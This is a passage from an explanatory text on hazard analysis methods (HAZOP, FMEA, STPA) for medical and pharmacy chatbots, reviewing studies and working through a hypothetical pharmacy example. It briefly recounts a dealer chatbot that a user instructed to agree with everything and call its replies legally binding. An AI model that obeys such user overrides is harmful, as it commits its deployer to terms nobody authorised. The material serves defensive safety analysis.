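Guide words apply to any software, so an analyst also has to know how chatbots in particular go wrong. Aftab built a taxonomy for this purpose, covering chatbots that talk directly to patients. Its four branches (software, hardware, user and environment) come from a model that aviation safety specialists use.

The software branch follows the stages of an older kind of chatbot. One component transcribes speech, another identifies what the user wants and details such as a drug name, a third selects the next action, and a fourth words the reply. Each has its own failure modes. For example, the third can fail to retain what the patient said earlier. If a patient mentions taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine, and later asks for a decongestant, the chatbot could then suggest one that may interact dangerously with lisinopril.

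The taxonomy's most useful distinction is between non-understanding and misunderstanding. In a non-understanding, the chatbot cannot match the message to any meaning it can handle, and it tells the user so. In a misunderstanding, it picks the wrong meaning and responds to that. In one misunderstanding, a user said their husband was losing consciousness and asked what to do. The chatbot asked for the husband's name and then displayed his contact details. A reply of "I don't understand" would have been irritating, but the user would have known to call an ambulance.

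Aftab traces many software failures to machine learning and separates faults in the training data from faults in the model. Rare emergencies, for example, make up a tiny share of most training data, so a model trained on it tends to mistake them for something more common.

Users and surroundings count as causes of failure, not as things that fail, and these causes can combine. A speech recogniser may cope with a strong accent in a quiet room, and with a native speaker in a noisy one, but fail badly when a strong accent and background noise occur together. A team that goes through the list one entry at a time could miss that.

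The taxonomy only partly fits the pharmacy's chatbot. Aftab wrote it for chatbots with separate components and does not claim it works for large language models. It has no entry for document search, so a team using it as a checklist could tick every item without fixing the missing headings.

### An insulin calculator and its safety case

Aftab tried the approach on a text chatbot that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy. It uses the same formula as the voice chatbot that transcribed 160 pounds as 116, with smaller multipliers earlier in pregnancy. Aftab drew the conversation as a sequence of messages and applied HAZOP guide words to each one.

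For "less", the failure was a weight of 7 when the patient meant 70. For "as well as", it was a patient also mentioning feeling tired, which sends the conversation off course. The worst case came from "other than", where the patient gives a weight in pounds and the chatbot takes it as kilograms. The chatbot would then calculate correctly from the wrong weight, and a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms) would get 138.6 units in the third trimester instead of 63.

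These deviations went into a hazard log as two entries, a wrong dose (catastrophic) and no dose at all (major). Aftab derived requirements from the log. The chatbot must ask for kilograms explicitly and have the patient confirm weight and trimester before it calculates. The training data must include both units, and the model must score at least 95% for picking out the two values.

The next step was a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Oil, nuclear and rail companies have long written them. Aftab's is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a format from the University of York. The top claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for calculating a patient's total daily dose. The claims on the next level are that each hazard is under control, and the claims below those are that the chatbot meets each requirement.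 The test reports that should prove them are at the bottom.

No test report supports the claim that the chatbot handles its own uncertainty. It needs to do so because a model can be very confident and still wrong. A check for implausible weights might not catch a mistaken entry of 154 kilograms, since some patients do weigh that much. The prototype has no mechanism for handling uncertainty, so Aftab marks the claim as undeveloped.

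Aftab built such a mechanism for another prototype, which sorts patients' descriptions of symptoms. That model classified 99.4% of familiar test sentences correctly. Its average uncertainty score was 0.098 on familiar sentences and 2.025 on unfamiliar ones, a gap wide enough for a monitor to detect and then ask the patient to rephrase.

The undeveloped claim shows why safety cases are useful. With a checklist, the team could have ticked "model accuracy tested" and moved on, whereas the diagram makes the gap in the argument visible. But the diagram can only reveal gaps in the argument about hazards that somebody has written down. If the log had left out confusion between pounds and kilograms, the diagram would have looked more complete.

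### A chatbot that phones cataract patients

The main case study in Aftab is Hinata, a pseudonym for a voice chatbot already in use that phones NHS patients after cataract surgery. It asks about five symptoms, including severe pain, new floaters and flashing lights, and decides whether the patient needs a clinical review. A clinical supervisor checks calls where speech recognition confidence is low.

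Aftab applied SHARD to the flows of information through the system. For the component that interprets answers, "wrong value" meant misunderstanding what the patient said about a symptom. The likely cause was insufficient or faulty training data. Most of the failures that could endanger a patient began in this component.

The guide words also applied to the supervisor, who could enter nothing, enter a decision before the call summary was ready, or enter the wrong decision. Aftab's recommendations included locking the fields until the summary appears. The taxonomy, which a specialist had built from the research literature, had no category for supervisor mistakes, so Aftab had to add one when analysing a real system.

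The resulting hazard log has four entries. The last column here gives the value on the NHS grid.

| Hazard | What can lead to it | Likelihood | Severity | Grid value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who needs a referral does not get one | Chatbot misinterprets or misses an answer, or supervisor enters the wrong decision | Low | Major | 3 |
| Patient gets an unnecessary referral | The same | Low | Minor | 1 |
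| Referral comes late | Supervisor delays it | Low | Major | 3 |
| Chatbot misidentifies the patient | Chatbot misinterprets or misses an answer | Low | Major | 3 |

Hinata's developers and clinicians agreed on the ratings in workshops. They judged severity by the worst plausible outcome, which for a missed referral was an undetected complication such as a detached retina, which can cause permanent loss of vision. Aftab then multiplied the ratings to get risk scores (4 × 2 = 8 for a missed referral, 2 × 2 = 4 for an unnecessary one), although the scores should be read from the printed grid, which gives 3 and 1. Both methods give the same verdicts here, "undesirable" and "acceptable", but the slip shows how readily people multiply ranks even when they have a grid to use.

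The likelihood ratings are harder to accept. Aftab's method calls for rating each hazard before accounting for any controls. But the workshop group rated a missed referral as unlikely because the chatbot reads its summary back to the patient and two reviewers check uncertain calls and a sample of the rest. The log therefore has no estimate of how likely a missed referral would be without these controls. A mistake by the supervisor is also one of the listed causes of a missed referral, yet the group relied on human review when it rated the hazard unlikely.

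Hinata's safety case is organized by hazard, like the one for insulin. It traces the missed referral to the model that interprets answers and the data behind that model. A second set of arguments addresses whether the evidence is trustworthy.

Aftab then interviewed three people about the results, one who had helped design Hinata and two clinicians who knew the follow-up process. They broadly agreed that the hazards were realistic. The other themes Aftab drew from the interviews were:

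- machine learning as a source of safety concerns
- the quality of training data
- human review as a control
- the safety case as a tool for governance, trust and communication
- the practical value of the method and its possible use elsewhere

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from two interviews, of about 40 and 30 minutes, with people close to the project, and Aftab alone analysed them. It is also much easier to recognise a listed hazard as realistic than to notice a missing one.

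### Would another team find the same failures?

The best test of that comes from hospitals. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team had seven members, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists from the same NHS trust, and held four 90-minute meetings.

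The teams drew similar maps of the process and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. If the teams had searched independently, and every failure had been equally easy to find, that overlap would imply about 147 failures in all (50 × 50 ÷ 17), 64 of which neither team listed. Those assumptions are too simple, and Shebl sometimes had to match one broad failure with several narrow ones, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how much two careful teams can miss.

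The scores differed even more. None of the 17 shared failures got the same RPN from both teams. Giving the drug to the wrong patient scored 12 with one team and 168 with the other. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the hospital had acted on every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have addressed 3 failures on the first team's list and 34 on the second's.

Some of the difference between the teams probably came from their membership. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. The second team's total was less than twice the first's without the detection score and more than three times the first's with it, which gives some support to the Veterans Administration's decision to leave detection until later.

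Two teams are a small sample, and other teams might have agreed more. But Shebl gave both teams the same instructions, starting point and facilitators, which is more consistency than most organisations would manage.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Fourteen health professionals had spent six hours on how these drugs go wrong without listing the possibility that a patient might not get one. "Omission" is the first guide word in SHARD, so a team using it would probably have thought of missed doses, though nobody tested this.

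The teams also rated failures as more severe than the staff who reported similar incidents did. The difference may arise because a team predicting a failure considers the harm it could cause, while a person reporting an incident knows that the patient turned out to be fine. Incident reports are also a poor standard for judging predictions, because hospital staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong.

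Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA helps a team understand a process but that hospitals should not rely on it alone to set priorities. They suggest that teams also use audits and incident reports. A new chatbot has no incidents yet, but the pharmacy chain could look at the questions customers already ask at the counter and by phone.

### Asking language models for more

A language model could do the work of an extra team at low cost. Nair, Court and colleagues tried this in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), on a radiotherapy planning system rather than a chatbot. The system, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines organs and tumours on a scan and drafts a treatment plan for staff to check. Experts had already analysed it twice, finding 68 failure modes in one part of the system and 290 in a later, wider study.

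Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers each chose a language model and questioned it in their own way. Some gave it the user manual, and others steered it towards particular kinds of fault. The four models produced 190 suggestions. The team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and also removed any that had appeared in the earlier studies, which left 79.

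Most of the 79 were minor. The experts gave them an average RPN of 36, and only three passed the threshold of 125 that Nair and colleagues took from the earlier work:

- staff skip the quality check because they think the software has done it (360)
- everyone assumes that somebody else is responsible (256)
- nobody has the job of checking the outlines (192)

Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, though they said that their own procedures already guarded against them.

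An earlier study had already listed the first of these as "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count theirs separately because staff miss the check through confusion about whose job it is, rather than because they trust the software's plan too much. An FMEA worksheet would list this as a new cause under the existing failure mode.

The models were poor at setting priorities. Their average RPN was 110, three times the experts' average, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. They also ranked the failures in a different order. Nair and colleagues measured agreement between the two rankings at 0.53, where chance would produce 0.5. They call this "modest agreement", which seems to overstate a result so close to chance. Expert rankings are an unreliable standard, though, since Shebl's two teams of professionals also disagreed with each other.

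The study has no comparison group, so it provides only limited evidence about the models. The people who questioned the models were experts with at least three years' experience of the system, so some of the ideas may have come from how they asked. A fresh team of people might also have found many failures, since each of Shebl's teams listed 33 that the other had not. On the other hand, the models included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current models are considerably stronger.

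A small deployer still has good practical reasons to use a model for this. The pharmacy chain could give a model the contractor's technical notes and a description of the loading script, and ask how each step could fail. Somebody would have to remove the bad suggestions, which were almost a quarter of the total in Nair and colleagues' study, not counting duplicates. The chain should also ask about the people around the chatbot, because none of the three top-scoring failures in the radiotherapy system involved a broken part.

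## Failures in which no part breaks

The pharmacy chain's FMEA worksheet would probably not include the case of the customer with an empty asthma inhaler and a three-day wait for a new one. Every part of the chatbot worked, so a team asking how each part could fail would have nothing to record.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes engineering accidents in which no part broke. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on the state's ferries, and they blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. In another, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander gave a false landing signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements,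 and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson and Thomas argue that methods like FMEA miss these accidents because those methods assume that a part behaves the same way alone as in the whole system. Their criticism is slightly unfair, since a team can treat staff and their tasks as parts, and the radiotherapy analysis found confusion about whose job it was to check. But nothing on an FMEA worksheet prompts a team to look for dangers that arise between two parts that both work.

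Their alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. The team works out who or what makes each decision, what information they have, and when the decision would be dangerous. The method has four steps.

### Losses and hazards

The team first lists the losses that customers, staff or anyone else with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The pharmacy chain might choose three:

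- **L1.** A customer dies or suffers an injury.
- **L2.** A stranger learns what medicine a customer takes.
- **L3.** Some customers get worse help than others for no good reason.

It then lists hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are at their worst. "The search fails" doesn't qualify, because it names a part and would narrow the team's attention to one cause too early. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten hazards. The chain might start with these:

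- **H1.** A customer who urgently needs a health professional does not know it, or is waiting for one who is not coming (L1, L3).
- **H2.** A customer has wrong or incomplete medical advice on the screen (L1).
- **H3.** A customer can see someone else's prescription (L2).

Many people with an empty inhaler would get through three days unharmed, but H1 stays on the list because the method deals with worst cases.

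### Who controls what

The second step is a diagram of controllers, which can be people, organisations or software. Those with more authority go higher up. Arrows pointing down show their decisions, and arrows pointing up show the feedback they receive. As a table, the pharmacy's diagram might look like this:

| Controller | Decisions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chain's online manager | Chatbot's instructions, hours when a pharmacist covers the chat | Monthly number of chats, average satisfaction score |
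| Contractor | Search, filters and hand-over rule | Software error reports |
| AI company | Which version of the model runs | Amount of use |
| Chatbot | What to answer, when to connect a customer to a pharmacist | Whatever the customer types |
| Duty pharmacist | What to advise, when to end a chat | Chats that the chatbot passes on |

As the right-hand column shows, the pharmacist sees only the chats that the chatbot passes on, and so can't notice one that it should have passed on but didn't. The manager's average score won't show it either.

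Gaps like this seem to be common. Google uses STPA on its own software, and Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that most developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on feedback. Google's engineers describe one such gap in an article for USENIX, a computing association. In 2021, a program that trims unused computing capacity received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and, as designed, calculated a cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but never notified anyone that it was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

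### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the team takes each decision and looks for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. Here they are for one of the chatbot's decisions, connecting a customer to a pharmacist:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Chatbot does not connect a customer whose inhaler will run out before the order is ready | H1 |
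| Wrongly given | Chatbot puts a customer in the queue for a pharmacist when none is on duty | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | Chatbot asks a breathless customer for a name, birth date and branch before connecting them | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Chatbot ends the connection after five minutes' silence, while the pharmacist is looking something up | H1, H2 |

Each entry has to state the context, because connecting a customer to a pharmacist is usually the right thing to do.

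The team treats people and suppliers the same way. The duty pharmacist might close a chat before the customer has mentioned a second medicine. The manager might end evening cover while the chatbot still offers customers a pharmacist. The AI company might switch to a new model version before the chain has tested it.

An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. The workshop group that rated the hazards of Hinata, the cataract chatbot, did the opposite.

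Even if the four types are "provably complete", as Leveson and Thomas say, the team still has to think of the contexts that go under each one. Someone who has never run out of an inhaler, for example, could easily leave the first cell of the pharmacy's table empty.

### Scenarios and constraints

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. A controller may follow a bad rule or have a false picture of the situation, often because feedback is wrong or missing. A correct decision can also go astray on its way to being carried out. The pharmacy chain might write three scenarios:

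- **The inhaler.** The customer did not ask for a person and the tool found the order, so nothing triggered the hand-over rule or prompted the chatbot to ask how much medicine was left.
- **The evening chat.** To save money, the manager ends pharmacist cover at eight o'clock. The contractor wrote the hand-over rule when cover ran until midnight. At nine, the chatbot tells a customer with chest pain that a pharmacist will join shortly. The manager assumed that the chatbot knew the hours, because it answers questions about opening times correctly, but those answers come from a page about the branches.
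- **The new model.** The AI company retires the old version of its model and gives three months' notice by email. The contractor set up the account, so the email goes to the contractor, whose work for the chain ended last year. The new version applies the instruction to "be brief" more strictly and leaves out the advice to contact a doctor the same day. The output filter passes the shorter answer because it still agrees with the documents.

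In the third scenario, the AI company gave notice, the contractor delivered what the chain had paid for, and the chain tested the chatbot it launched. An FMEA by any one of them could have missed the problem.

The team turns the scenarios into safety constraints:

1. Before the chatbot gives a waiting time for a prescription, it must find out whether the customer's medicine will run out first. If it will, the chatbot must connect the customer to a pharmacist or direct them to urgent care.
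2. The chatbot must offer a pharmacist only while one is logged in, and must otherwise show the number of an out-of-hours service.
3. No new version of the model may answer customers until the chain has repeated its tests on medicine questions. A named person at the chain must receive the AI company's notices.

Each constraint traces back through a scenario and a hazard to a loss, and identifies somebody who can act. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, count this traceability among the method's main benefits for AI. The constraints also need checking. The first will send more customers to the duty pharmacist, who may then have less time for each. The third depends partly on the AI company, and a small client may have little influence over when that company retires a model.

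### Unfairness as a loss

STPA was developed for systems such as aircraft and power plants, but its definition of a loss is broad enough to include unfair treatment. Rismani and colleagues define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values. They applied the method to a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system that doses insulin automatically and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps still applied with some adjustments, for example for models whose workings are hard to inspect. They point out the difficulty that people disagree about what counts as harm from AI, whereas everybody agrees that a plane crash is a loss.

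Suppose the pharmacy's hand-over rule recognises "Can I speak to a pharmacist?" but not the ways people with little English might ask the same thing. Those customers would get a pharmacist less often, which is loss L3. The unsafe action is a hand-over "not given", and a likely scenario is that the contractor tested the rule only on sentences its own staff had written. The chain would still have to decide how large a difference between groups to accept, which STPA can't determine.

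In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) build a procedure around "ethical losses", replace unsafe actions with "unethical AI actions", and try the procedure on software that shortlists job applicants. They name fairness as a possible loss, but their worked tables cover transparency. In one example, the loss is the ability to explain a decision to users, the hazard is a wrong explanation, one possible cause is an unsuitable explanation method, and the constraint is that the system "must not provide the wrong explanation". Several of their hazards only reword the loss. For instance, "loss of documentation" about the data becomes "required documentation" not obtained. A team that copied this pattern for fairness could fill in every table and still not learn which customers get worse help, or why.

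*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) covers the case closest to the pharmacy's, an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to suggest entries for their analysis. They listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses, and 145 losses, ranging from inaccurate information to a lack of community engagement. From these they derived 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50.

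One of the 50 hazards was that the assistant might recommend trails during dangerous conditions, and Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated hazards like this without a systematic analysis. But they designed measures for only three others: weak personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. The lack of a dashboard is a missing remedy, which suggests that they had begun to list desirable features instead of dangers. The later steps were more productive. Hong and colleagues realised that nothing in their design made an operator look at the new dashboard, so they called for automatic alerts and a monthly check-in with the operator.

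### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and much more, at far lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and the only evidence they cite for the claim is workshop presentations.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) provides better evidence. Three groups, with 21 students in total, each analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system. The third method was fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

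| Method | Average share of all safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so most of its advantage may come from working longer. The gap might have been wider without the two-hour limit on each session, which the STPA groups almost reached. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", but the three shares add up to 100%, so they don't account for dangers that all three methods missed. They also don't measure how serious the requirements were. The participants were beginners, and each method produced only three group reports.

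*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a variant that also covers how developers build a machine-learning model and what its inner functions do. It reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA found more but was more complex and took longer. This fits the students' results, in that a team that examines more decisions finds more problems and needs more time.

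Nobody seems to have compared STPA with FMEA on a chatbot. Hong and colleagues analysed a chatbot, but with only one method and one team. The case for using STPA on the pharmacy's chatbot therefore rests mainly on the method's design, which directs attention to hand-overs, suppliers and missing feedback.

### Labour and expertise

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per control action, and 320 scenarios. Google's engineers say their analyses have uncovered hundreds of scenarios and that an analysis takes "engineer-weeks". That may not be much more than the 96 staff hours a typical hospital FMEA takes, but Google has in-house experts.

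Expertise is harder to find. Holthaus found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control diagram. A three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half the registrants came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. The pharmacy chain would probably need outside help for a full analysis, but it could still do the first two steps itself, since a Google team spotted missing feedback as soon as it had drawn a four-box diagram.

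Language models can do some of the work of listing hazards. Hong and colleagues generated theirs this way in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite earlier attempts in which at most half of a model's output was correct, but they report high accuracy after giving GPT-4o the whole control diagram.

A tool like this can also mislead the people who rely on it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built one and applied STPA to it in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). They treated the language model, the automatic checks, the comparison between models, the block on exporting reports and the engineer in charge as controllers. The hazards included a report released with unresolved errors, instructions that change between runs, and a system description altered to manipulate the analysis. They used these hazards to derive eight rules for running such a tool, including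 logging every call to the model, recording which version produced each result, and blocking the export of any report that fails the checks.

Tetteh and colleagues then had language models analyse the tool's design to see whether they would produce the same rules. A pair of strong models produced all eight and a weaker pair produced three, so a deployer's choice of model could matter a great deal. However, the researchers scored the analyses by searching the text for set patterns, which can show that an analysis mentions a subject but not that it handles it well. They also report that the score did not rise as they gave the model more safety principles, and was highest with none. An earlier jump to a perfect score disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. If the pharmacy chain used a model for its own STPA, it could at least save the prompts, the replies and the model's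 version with its hazard log, so that someone could later check where each entry came from.

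## Which failures can be foreseen

FMEA, guide words and STPA all depend at some point on someone thinking of the right failure or circumstances. A team can't fairly be blamed for missing a failure nobody could have predicted, but not having thought of a failure isn't always an excuse.

### Foreseeable and foreseen

A failure is *foreseeable* if a competent team could have predicted it before release from what it knew or could easily have found out. It is *foreseen* if somebody on the team did predict it. The pharmacy's missing headings were foreseeable, because a look at a few stored passages would have revealed them, but nobody foresaw them. (Courts also use foreseeability as a test, with conditions of their own.)

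Whether a failure can be foreseen depends largely on how precisely it is described. "The chatbot will give a wrong answer" is true of every chatbot, but it is too general to suggest a remedy. No team could have predicted that a particular customer would ask about benazepril one day in March and get a sentence about Benadryl. A useful description falls between these and is just specific enough to suggest a remedy, such as "the search returns the right paragraph about the wrong medicine".

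*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the makers did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The word "misuse" is misleading, because the user has often done nothing wrong.

A failure can be foreseeable even if it has nothing to do with the chatbot's purpose. Suppose a shop's chatbot helps people choose shoes, and a customer writes that they want to die. This is very unlikely in any one conversation, but if one message in 20,000 is like this (an invented rate), a chatbot that receives 40,000 messages a month will get about two. The shop can expect such messages without knowing who will write them or in what words, so it can decide in advance to show a crisis line and offer a person to talk to.

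Whether a failure is foreseeable depends on who is assessing the chatbot and when. In December 2023, a user told a Californian Chevrolet dealer's sales chatbot to agree with everything and to call each reply legally binding, then offered one dollar for a new car. A developer who knew how readily language models follow a user's instructions could have predicted this, but the dealer, who had bought a finished product, probably could not. Since the story spread, anyone who sells through a chatbot has had fair warning.

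Attachment is harder to judge. Suppose a widower asks the pharmacy's chatbot about his tablets, likes the friendly reply and comes back every evening to chat. The chain could have foreseen that this might happen, because people confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, in the 1960s. The chain's own instruction to "be brief and friendly" also makes it a little more likely. But nobody could say in advance how many customers would grow attached to the chatbot. The chain would also struggle to notice afterwards, because every message is harmless, every reply is correct and the logs contain no names. It seems fair to blame the chain if it never considered attachment, but not if it misjudged how common it would be.

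### The argument that mapping is futile

Some people doubt that looking for a chatbot's failures before release is worthwhile. Users can type anything, in any order, so a team cannot list every input, and it cannot analyse inputs it has not listed. The doubters conclude that the team will identify the failures that are easy to think of but miss the ones that matter.

This argument has some merit. The view that safety is the ability to adapt starts from much the same observation, and the hospital teams in Shebl's study spent six hours looking for possible failures in the use of two antibiotics without listing a missed dose.

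A team can list kinds of input without listing every input. Aftab could foresee that some patients would give their weight in pounds without writing down every weight they might type. The web page for Microsoft's *HAX Playbook*, a planning tool for chatbots and similar products, says that anticipating every failure before a system exists is hard, but that common types are foreseeable because AI models are simplifications of the world. Nobody knows whether a list of kinds is complete. Even with STPA's four types of unsafe action, the team still has to think of the circumstances in which an action would be unsafe.

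A team can foresee some of the important failures before release, because old failures recur. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publicly reported incidents involving language-model applications and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. A team can easily think to put "tells customers something false" on its list. The finding is somewhat biased, since users and journalists can only report failures they recognise, and a false statement in a screenshot is easier to recognise than a slow change in somebody's habits.

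Some omissions from a deployer's list of risks are predictable too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) collects 3,588 mentions of risk from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models on the website Hugging Face. Many mentions repeat the same risks in different words, and they mainly describe technical problems such as bugs, inefficiency and poor output. A deployer that copied its list from its supplier's model card could expect it to miss mostly risks that arise from how people use the chatbot.

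The least convincing reply from defenders of mapping is that a team can still rank the failures on an incomplete map and spend its time on the worst. Shebl's two teams had no failure in common in their top fives, so a ranking may be trustworthy only where the differences are huge, as between an overdose and a rambling answer about parking.

So the sceptics are partly right, because a team can't infer from a long list of failures that nothing else will go wrong. The problem is worst for new kinds of product, which have few past failures to learn from. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) classified AI products listed on the website Product Hunt. "Autonomous agents" made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those it added from the following twenty months. Chatbots that also act on the user's behalf have a much shorter public record of failures than those that only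 answer questions.

### Learning from early users

If a team can't foresee everything, it could release the chatbot to a few people and learn from what happens. OpenAI calls its version of this "iterative deployment". Supporters argue that real users do things the team would never think of in a workshop, and that watching them provides evidence instead of guesses about how the chatbot fails. A small release also limits the damage from each unexpected failure, and the team can fix the chatbot before giving it to more people. On this view, months of analysis before anyone has used the chatbot mostly make the team more confident than it should be.

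The obvious reply is that early users bear the harm. They receive wrong advice that later users are spared, and showing them a screen that says answers may be wrong hardly means they have agreed to this.

A small release is also unlikely to reveal rare harms. In a test with 2,000 users, like the one for GOV.UK Chat, a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 has only about an 18% chance of harming anyone, so the test would probably miss it. If the fault harms one user in 100, the test will almost certainly reveal it, provided that somebody notices, but about 20 people will be harmed.

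Supporters can fairly answer that a full launch would have harmed many more people. That is a good argument for releasing in stages, but the pharmacy chain should still check first, so that it does not discover through a pregnant customer a problem it could have found by reading its own document store. The chain could also limit the first month's use to its own pharmacists, who would recognise a wrong answer about benazepril and would not act on it.

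### Language models that suggest harms

Several tools are meant to help a team foresee a wider range of problems. In some, a language model proposes harms for a product that the user describes. AHA! generates examples of how a failure might affect different groups of people. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

The most careful test of this idea is in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). In ten workshops, 54 people played the developers of either a companion chatbot called Salieri or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Each team listed benefits, risks and remedies on a shared digital board. Half the teams had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4.1, which could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find related incidents. Some teams also followed a set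 method, such as thinking through what a particular user would see, hear and feel.

For the companion chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, but most of the increase was in benefits and remedies:

| Ideas about the companion chatbot | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 |
| Remedies | 78 | 54 |

The gain in risks was 20%. For the kidney system it was smaller still, at 46 risks against 42.

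Govers and colleagues also had five people who work in law or AI engineering rate each idea. For the chatbot, the raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible, more likely and more severe, but not more original. For the kidney system, the assisted teams' risks scored higher only on how specific they were to that use. Higher plausibility doesn't necessarily help in a search for overlooked failures, because a team would often have thought of the most plausible risks anyway. The chatbot comparison also covered only six workshops, three with AI and three without, so one unusually talkative team could have shifted the totals.

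The risks also differed in kind. People tended to think of risks involving whole systems and longer periods, while the AI mostly suggested risks involving what the model could or couldn't do. If that holds generally, a language model would be more likely to warn the pharmacy chain about hallucination than about the widower who comes back every evening.

The participants didn't want the AI to do their thinking. An earlier version interrupted every few minutes with ideas, and one person called it "patronising". With the final version, teams mostly asked for help when they were stuck or short of time, and under a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. One participant noticed that people became less critical of the AI's suggestions when they were in a hurry, which is a reason not to leave the exercise until the week before launch.

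Participants who had used the AI for the companion chatbot were also less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it might be one, but a team that feels better about a product after listing its risks could have stopped worrying too soon.

### Stories for people who don't care

All this assumes that the team wants to find failures. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance staff had written templates, workflows and training on responsible AI ("RAI"), which the data scientists largely ignored. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. One team filled in its templates after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied.

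Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar headlines about biased hiring software no longer affected people who worked on something else, so they used language models to write "sticky stories", short accounts of severe and surprising harm from the reader's own kind of product. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. Eventually, the one employee who depends on the lift is trapped in it for hours during the annual shareholder meeting.

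In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary AI-written ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm. Most of the participants had no special interest in the subject, whereas volunteers for studies of responsible AI tools are often already keen, as Nahar and colleagues point out. The study measured effort and variety, so it doesn't show whether the harms people identified were likely to happen.

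The software in the lift story did what its designers intended, as in the inhaler case. A similar story might have prompted somebody at the pharmacy chain to ask which customers the chatbot serves worst when it works normally.

### Other people's incidents

Real incidents are useful because they show failures that have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems, and AIAAIC also covers controversies. A deployer can search both, but must work out which of the thousands of entries are relevant to its own product. Farsight, a tool for people writing prompts for an AI application, looks for incident reports whose wording resembles the prompt. BLIP summarises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

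RiskLens compares products with incidents by their features as well as their wording. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products using the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of output. Each matching feature adds a fixed amount to the incident's score, such as 1.18 for technology, 1.06 for field of use, 0.86 for technical setting and 0.76 for output. Similar wording also adds to the score. RiskLens then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the incidents.

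Suppose the pharmacy chain looked up its chatbot in RiskLens. A hospital incident that matched only on technology and field would get 2.24 points before wording was counted. A bank incident that matched on technology, setting and output would get 2.80 and rank higher. This ranking can be useful because a failure in another industry may have the same mechanism. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens picked an incident in which users of the companion service Character AI could see other people's private conversations, and the pharmacy's prescription tool could fail in the same way.

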